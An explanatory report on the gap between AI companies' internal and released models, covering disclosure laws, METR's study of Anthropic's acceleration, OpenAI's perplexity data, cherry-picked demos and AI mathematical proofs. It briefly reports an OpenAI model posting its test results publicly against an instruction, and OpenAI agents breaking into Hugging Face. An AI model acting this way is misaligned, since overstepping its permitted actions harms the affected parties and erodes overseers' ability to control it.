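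All of these sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies' statements don't contradict them. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. There is also public evidence from mathematics. Axios reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

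Axios doesn't give the lag in months, any test scores or a comparison with 2025. It describes a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it, which is different from the gap between internal and public models. The two may be connected, since a company that can't control a model has good reason not to sell it. OpenAI temporarily withdrew its mathematics model even from internal use after the model posted its test results on a public website despite an instruction to keep them private. But a model could be hard to control and still be only slightly better than the public ones.

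Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. Delaying pretraining postpones both the model's internal use and its public release, so it slows progress without lengthening the time between the two.

Part of the apparent change in 2026 comes from better information. Outsiders have a training date for Model 2 because Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. Nobody has published similar dates for most models from 2024 and 2025, so outsiders may not know about models from those years that stayed unreleased for a long time. Mythos Preview was also the first model for which Anthropic published a full safety document without making the model generally available, so any earlier models it kept internal would have been harder to notice.

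The capability gap between internal and public models can also widen while the lag stays the same. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month lag produces a gap of 3.5 points, or 7 points if progress inside the company doubles in speed. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which implies a wider gap at that company even if it held each model back no longer than it used to. The evidence supports a widening gap in 2026 for the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is or how much of the change comes from longer delays.

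### What outsiders are entitled to know

Three American states have AI safety laws that address companies' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. According to Transformer, Illinois's SB 315 will require outside auditors from January 2028 to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. The California and New York laws have nearly identical wording on internal use. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also review their safeguards when they decide to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

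In California and New York, the public gets a report on a specific model only when the developer releases that model, because both states' laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. An early version of SB 53 would have made the quarterly reports public, but according to Transformer, companies fought this requirement and legislators dropped it. Stix and colleagues, who reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in 2025, had hoped that courts and regulators could read "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use. The definitions in these two laws rule that out, which is why their separate clauses on internal use matter.

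It isn't settled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to speed up work on its commercial models shouldn't qualify for that exemption. Pistillo sets out arguments for and against the Act covering internal use, treats the question as open, and finds the research exemption especially complex.

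| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably, but unsettled |
| What regulators receive about an internal model | Confidential quarterly summaries | Confidential quarterly summaries | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty applies throughout the model's life |

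Kwon and Casper find three recurring gaps in these rules, the first of which is scope. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can decide for itself when ordinary development becomes internal use that it must review. New York requires large developers to register, but the state does not learn from registration which models they have.

The rules also leave a gap in timing, because they suit products that come out in distinct versions, while a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools. Suppose a company assesses a model in January and then changes it a little every day. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

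The last gap is that regulators receive summaries, not test data, and cannot check them independently. By contrast, American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. In the EU, a developer owes a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market, which Kwon and Casper argue leaves regulators uninformed about internal models. But they also cite a passage in the AI Act's preamble under which a company that builds a model into a system for its own use should count as having placed it on the market. If that reading holds, the detailed report might be due for internal models too, which would weaken their claim.

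Enforcement is also weak. In California a single science adviser reviews the quarterly reports, and according to Transformer the state couldn't compel a company to act on a worrying one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI policy, pointed out that even this incident apparently wouldn't have met the reporting threshold under any of the three state laws. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its mathematics model's unauthorised posting at least ten weeks after it happened.

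None of these rules gives the public a right to know how capable the companies' most advanced internal models are. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures that would come closer. Developers would report how their internal models score on a few tests relevant to AI research, how those models differ from the public ones, and what share of internal computing goes to them. They would update the scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major change to a model.

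A company could reasonably object that such reports would alert its rivals to a new model long before release and might push them to go faster. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made a similar argument, reported by ETV Bharat, when he defended the redactions in METR's study partly by saying that the details could give others a roadmap. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing brief summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. If the summaries included the scores, the public's knowledge of the companies' most capable internal models would usually be no more than about three months out of date, even for models that are never released. The tests would need regular replacement, though, because the strongest models may already score close to the maximum on the two that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

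## What the trend looks like when unreleased models are included

Two disclosures in November 2026 let outsiders see the trend with unreleased models included. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI published a history of its base models on 22 November. Both show progress inside the company speeding up partway through. If release timing alone made progress look sudden, they would show a steady climb instead.

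### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company pretrains models and applies reinforcement learning, the amount of computing power it uses for training, and counts of the code its employees produced. They also interviewed about 15 key employees on a list of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for this work, although the AI companies it works with give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

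The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. According to Zvi, the public version centres on a single index and a few other estimates, and METR implies that the evidence it couldn't publish makes a stronger case.

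That index is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies Epoch AI's statistical method to a larger set of results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation. The internal and public results overlap little, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable with a score on the public index. Anthropic has published the AECI only as a plot, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image.

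To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a dividing date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With October 2025 as the dividing date, METR found a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic's scores rose about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more with the choice of method.

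The ratio is also sensitive to the earlier slope. The recent line rises 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. METR warned that this earlier pace might have been unusually slow. If a normal pace were 20 points a year, recent growth would be only about 1.45 times normal.

The chart includes Anthropic's three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They are why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Zvi writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

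### One jump at Mythos or a faster trend?

Before METR's report, a reader of the public data could reasonably believe that Anthropic had made one large leap and then returned to its old pace. On the AECI, the trend line through the company's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above the line, within the margin of error. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* described Mythos Preview as about half a year of normal progress in two months, and asked whether it was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

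A rough calculation shows how a single leap would affect METR's estimate. Suppose that Anthropic's models kept improving by 15 points a year and that Mythos added six points once. The total for the year would be 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. A line fitted to evenly spaced models would give a higher ratio, up to about 1.6, because a jump in the middle of the year makes the line steeper. METR's estimate is 1.9, but its interval starts at 1.5, so the interval alone doesn't rule out a single leap.

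Better evidence comes from METR's addition of the newest models, which raised the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, the ratio would have stayed about the same or slowly fallen. Zvi thinks the rise rules out the single-leap account, but it is small compared with the uncertainty and depends on three models.

A jump followed by faster progress fits the data at least as well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only and with one model family at a time. dprkay agrees with Zvi that the chart rules out a jump alone, but finds that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The trend is hard to read partly because Anthropic's models come in different sizes. Mythos is a larger family than Opus, and dprkay assumes that Model 4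 belongs to it because it scores so well. A chart that ends with a larger model can make progress over time look faster than it was.

The redrawn charts also allow a rough estimate of how much capability Anthropic was keeping back. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the chart as two public models, and dprkay infers that each pair shares the same pretraining. The unreleased versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate or six at the old one. The gap could be much larger for Model 4, which has no matching public model on the chart.

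Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer and somewhat larger, but most of it was already visible. Anthropic's 1.7 estimate predates the newest models, and the acceleration also appears on the public index.

### Why Anthropic's curve bent

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's rough guess that AI's contribution to Anthropic's research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

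The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The public index's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled and then stayed roughly constant. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were still poor.

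METR's conclusions partly allow for this. METR attributes most of today's acceleration to AI but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, would also be a poor baseline, because Anthropic would have lacked a gain during that time that OpenAI already had.

A one-off gain from a new training method should leave Anthropic on a faster but straight trend line, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep steepening the line. METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration, and one reason it lists is that some growth rates show signs of having risen further. Readers can't weigh those signs properly while so much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, ETV Bharat reported.

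If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's frontier has accelerated only once. OpenAI led after it accelerated, and Anthropic overtook it after a similar acceleration. That would explain how Anthropic could double its pace in late 2025 while the best public score kept rising by about 14 points a year.

### OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5

OpenAI's log-perplexity scores cover only pretraining. The table shows each score converted to the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, which is easier to read.

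| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Scores were flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and Zvi points out that they began to improve again with GPT-5.3. By GPT-6.2 they had fallen a long way (lower is better), and OpenAI has an internal model that scores better still. If GPT-5.2 scored about 0.9, the fall to 0.76 was almost twice as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it happened within about a year.

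During the years when OpenAI's base models barely improved, the public saw some of the largest advances in AI, including the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Outsiders therefore couldn't have inferred the base models' progress from the products, or the reverse.

The flat period had practical causes. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the growth of earlier generations would have required a run of about 10^27 calculations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 specialised chips OpenAI had at the start of that year, and probably more. Companies had also found cheaper ways to improve their models. The article described this as a pause in scaling,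 and researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the old trend. An attentive outsider could therefore have predicted that growth in pretraining compute would speed up again, though not when or by how much.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its steeper curve in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. AI did help design OpenAI's latest models. METR estimates that AI has played a much larger role in Anthropic's progress. The two companies may differ, but part of the gap may come from who is reporting, since OpenAI is describing its own progress and METR is an outside evaluator.

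Some people inside OpenAI were surprised too. Pachocki says the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another in a Slack thread. He says it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at that score. If so, even a smooth fall in log-perplexity can produce a sudden new ability and surprise people who have all the data. Zvi accepts the story but doubts it proves that the lower score caused the results, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

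### Could the shape be an artefact?

OpenAI may not have adjusted its figures for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary, called o200k. According to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, changing the vocabulary can change the perplexity. Suppose a model scores an average of 0.91 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer divides the passage into 900 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well still has a total of 910, but its average rises to 1.01.

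This kind of change would make newer models look worse than they are, so some of the flat period after GPT-4 could hide real improvement. The true curve would then be smoother than OpenAI's chart. The fall in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI would have had to switch again, to a tokenizer that divides text into smaller pieces. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

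The small test sample casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the shape of the curve. All 13 models were scored on the same sample, so an unusually difficult passage would raise every score and move the whole curve up without bending it. But the sample is OpenAI's own code, and a model could get much better at predicting that code without improving as much elsewhere, so Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape is an artefact is worth testing. OpenAI could score the same models on several other kinds of unseen text. If the bend appeared in all of them, the choice of sample couldn't explain it.

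In a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers have also pointed out that a low score can't show that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Another weakness on Pachocki's list is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. This affects how to read the recent fall. If the minimum is 0.60, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove almost half of what remained, although it would look only half as large on the chart. A curve that seems to be levelling off near the minimum could therefore still represent rapid progress.

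### Who else has published figures

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He didn't suggest a first limit or a date.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test sample, which Suleyman described as roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure, MAI-2 Base trails OpenAI's best base model, which scores 0.76 or lower. Without OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders could have compared MAI-2 only with OpenAI's released models.

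Anthropic and Google had not published scores when Zvi wrote about OpenAI's disclosure. Zvi urged Anthropic to publish its scores, but noted that the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December. Even if Anthropic's scores couldn't be compared with OpenAI's, dated scores for its own base models could show whether its pretraining accelerated in late 2025 or whether the gains came from later stages of training.

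## Demos, previews and announcements before public access

A video, a test score or a mathematical proof from an unreleased model can change people's beliefs immediately, even though outsiders can't try the model. In February 2024 OpenAI showed the first clips from Sora, its video generator, and the film producer Tyler Perry put an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studios on hold. The public couldn't use Sora for another ten months.

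A developer can promise more in an announcement than people eventually get. It may pick the best outputs to show, use far more computing power than a customer would, or release a different model from the one it demonstrated.

### The best of many tries

Suppose that a video generator makes a good clip with probability p on each try, and that the developer makes n independent tries. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one good clip is

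1 − (1 − p)^n

If the generator succeeds one time in ten and the developer tries 30 times, this comes to 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

A viewer can therefore learn little about reliability from one good clip. After 30 tries, a generator that works half the time and one that works a tenth of the time will both almost certainly have produced something worth showing. If the developer had tried only once, the better generator would have been five times as likely to produce a good clip. The clip does prove that the system can produce such a result at least once.

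The formula assumes that the tries are independent. If a generator can't draw a certain scene, more tries won't help, but the developer can choose another scene.

OpenAI gave a few artists early access to Sora. One group, shy kids, used it to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a balloon for a head. One member of the group guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, and they also corrected shots by hand. Film-makers discard most of what they shoot with a camera too, so this ratio isn't a failure rate, but viewers saw none of the discarded footage. OpenAI did take some steps to reduce this kind of selection. It published several failed clips, and on the day of the preview its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited strangers to suggest prompts and posted results within hours, though he chose which suggestions to use.

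### Bigger budgets and different products

On 6 December 2023 Google announced its Gemini models with a six-minute video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and answer aloud without delay. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the next day. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It later confirmed that its staff had given the model still images and written prompts. In one scene Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from three silent hand gestures, but according to Google's written account, staff had shown it pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game.

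Gemini could interpret the pictures in Google's 2023 demo video, but the live assistant shown there did not exist. Gemini Ultra, the most capable version, reached the public in February 2024 without live video conversation, which Google brought to ordinary phone users in 2025. The video was misleading about what Google had at the time, though it fairly previewed what the company would sell later.

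When OpenAI previewed its video model Sora in February 2024, the clips ran for up to a minute. The version it released that December, Sora Turbo, was faster but made clips of up to 20 seconds, or shorter ones for most subscribers. OpenAI warned that Sora Turbo often got physics wrong.

The best-measured case is OpenAI's o3, which the ARC Prize foundation scored as a preview in December 2024 and as a released model in April 2025. ARC Prize tests AI systems on puzzles with coloured grids. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles private.

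| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

The top score took 172 times as much computing as the 75.7% result and, on ARC Prize's first estimate, cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. The extra computing added twelve points. The rest of the fall to 53% has several causes, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI had trained the preview on most of ARC Prize's public practice puzzles, but told ARC Prize that it hadn't trained the released model on them. The released model also used less computing at every setting and was tuned for chat and other products.

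OpenAI's previous model, o1, had scored roughly 30%, so the released model delivered about half the improvement that the preview had shown even with its smaller computing budget. ARC Prize disclosed the extra training and the computing power used in December, but the headline score was more widely reported than those details.

The two versions of o3 also scored differently on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score above 25% for the preview, and Epoch AI measured the released model at about 10%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI used an updated set of problems and OpenAI had probably used more computing power. These differences also make estimates of how far ahead of the trend o3 was in December 2024 less reliable if they treat the preview and the released model as the same.

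### Mathematical results from unreleased models

A proof is easier to check than a video. Outsiders can confirm that it is correct without access to the model that produced it. They can't tell from the proof how many attempts the model needed, how much computing it used or how much people helped.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the gold-medal threshold. Acharya and Delaney pointed out that OpenAI would not release the model for months. Three former medallists graded the model's proofs for OpenAI, which published them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini whose answers the olympiad's own graders had marked.

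The best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far worse. MathArena, an academic project that tests AI on new competition problems, gave it 13 points, below the bronze threshold, even after choosing its best answer from 32 attempts at each problem. The related model Google released in August was a faster version that Google itself rated at bronze level.

Three months later, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

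In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them, and mathematicians objected that nobody could check the claim. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, a kind of total that demo videos almost never include. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but the ratio isn't a success rate, because a family can hold several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant.

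Selecting successful attempts does less harm when a computer can check which ones succeeded. A mathematician can use a system that fails ten times out of eleven if a program reliably discards the failures. Computers can check proofs written in the programming language Lean, and OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs.

OpenAI published about half the results without full verification, according to a company representative's statement to Retraction Watch cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI found these problems in its own audit, so 17 is the minimum number of manuscripts with problems.

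Human checking of the papers has been uneven. One paper proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has condensed its 49 pages to half a page. Other papers have been hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article's author also prompted the public model GPT-5.6 Sol for an assessment, and its output labelled one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because the model that produced it was presumably much stronger.

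OpenAI's computing budgets varied widely. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result from the standard procedure took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, an amount a customer might reasonably buy. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and which it claimed to have solved in September. Two mathematicians working on the same problem, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which it denies. Many people find the solution credible, though it has no formal recognition yet.

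### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable proof. By the next day the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had certified the result. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their statement, which sets out four checks:

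- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

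Using different checkers matters because Lean has had bugs, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines and still found it correct. The joint statement covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis.

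The parts of the announcement that a computer couldn't check were less reliable. Alpöge wrote that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

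In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so this one doesn't yet qualify. Their objection is about what mathematics has gained. It doesn't undermine the evidence about AI, because the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands why.

It is harder to judge how much the proof reveals about Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the work with less guidance or a smaller budget. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI. It reportedly has gaps, but if mathematicians can repair them, Claude's success would be weaker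 evidence of superhuman ability, because the problem was within one person's reach. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also questions whether the intelligence behind the proof extends far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

### Early warnings and false impressions

Previews can warn people about models that aren't yet public. Anyone who followed the olympiad result knew in July 2025 that companies had much better mathematical models than the public did, and Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview later served as a similar warning. A single preview makes the surprise come earlier but no smaller, while several small previews should reduce it, since each one leaves less to be surprised about later.

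Demos and announcements can also make people expect too much or too little. The Gemini video led people to think that a live assistant already existed. The retracted Erdős claim could have had the opposite effect by persuading people that AI was far from solving open problems. Seven months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years.

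Even a run of genuine results gave little warning of the Riemann proof. In August 2026 Anthropic published a new result on a related question, which an unreleased Claude had found after failing to prove the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes claim and its 722 manuscripts followed. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

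Secrecy explains only part of that surprise. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for six weeks, according to a BBC account cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it late on 15 November, five days before he announced it. He apparently waited for Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. But as late as August, Anthropic itself did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

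## ChatGPT in November 2022: new access to an existing capability

OpenAI's staff knew how capable ChatGPT was when the company opened it to the public on 30 November 2022, but the public's reaction still astonished them. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. Developers could already pay to use close relatives of that model. If a paid programming interface counts as public access, the public frontier barely moved that day; otherwise, the public received about two and a half years of progress at once.

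### From GPT-3 to a free chat page

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. The model continued whatever text it received, and OpenAI (2020) explained that users could steer it by showing it examples of the task. Asking a plain question often didn't work. John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these early models worked like autocomplete and might answer a question with more questions.

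At first, OpenAI gave only approved customers access to GPT-3, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat later reported that by March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the model in more than 300 apps. That November, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. This widened access without changing the model, and it drew far less attention than ChatGPT later did. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that copywriting was the only use of GPT-3 that people had managed to build a real business on.

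OpenAI next made its models easier to use. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that staff took prompts from API customers, had contractors give feedback on them, and trained the models on the results. This produced InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022. InstructGPT tried to carry out a request, whereas GPT-3 would only have continued the text. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

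The GPT-3.5 models were better at language and code, and OpenAI trained one of them for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI converted its InstructGPT examples into dialogues, mixed them with the new ones, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely, and repeated the process several times. It described the method as the same as InstructGPT's, with slight differences in data collection.

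| Step | Capability | Ease of use | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API, June 2020 | Could attempt almost any task in English text | Users had to write text for the model to continue | Approved customers, then any developer in a supported country from November 2021 |
| InstructGPT, early 2022 | Better at doing what the user wanted | Plain instructions worked | API customers |
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | Better at language and code | Little change | API customers |
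| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Little change on standard tests, but fewer invented facts | Ordinary conversation, with follow-up questions | The general public, free |

### What OpenAI's staff expected

Few people at OpenAI expected a hit. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried the chatbot and liked it, but nobody raved about it. A week before the launch, Murati worried that it wasn't good enough. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), research chief Mark Chen recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five answers acceptable. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president announced a million users within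 five days.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the same podcast that on the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the third day he thought the craze would die off, and by the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. At the Christmas party, Altman was still telling staff that interest would fade.

Their inside knowledge made their forecasts worse. They had been using GPT-4 since August, and Altman said that GPT-3.5 no longer seemed very good to them. Chen added that people who build models get used to each new ability so quickly that they struggle to imagine how it looks to someone seeing it for the first time. Most of the public had no better model to compare ChatGPT with. Going by METR's time horizons, GPT-4 may have been roughly eight times ahead of the model behind ChatGPT. The gap was probably smaller on launch day, since Schulman remembers early versions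 of GPT-4 as brilliant at times but unreliable.

Experience with similar systems didn't help outsiders predict the reaction either. In the post by Buck and Anders, Shlegeris says the reaction surprised him too, although he had already talked to chatbots that ran on language models.

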